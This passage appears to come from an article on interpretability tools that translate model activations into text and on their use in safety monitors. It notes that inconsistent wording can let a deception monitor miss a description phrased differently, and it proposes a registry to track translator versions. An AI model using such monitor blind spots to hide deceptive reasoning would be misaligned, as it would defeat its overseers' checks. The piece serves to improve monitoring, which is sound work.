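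Anthropic's interpretability team used to try to break models down completely into interpretable parts, but Lindsey says it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

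This objection is more serious than the turnover of models because, if it is right, safety teams may not need a list of features at all. But text descriptions still have a naming problem. Boggust and colleagues found that language models rarely describe the same latent in the same words twice, and something similar could happen with whole activations. A monitor that searches descriptions for "deception" might miss one that mentions "keeping the user from finding out". Researchers who doubt a description also have to check it another way, such as by changing an identified part of the model and observing the effect.

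The translator is a trained network, and another version might describe the same activation differently. Anyone who cites a description would therefore need to give the translator's version, the model, the layer and the position in the text. A registry could supply identifiers for these and store test results, even if nobody named most of the latents.
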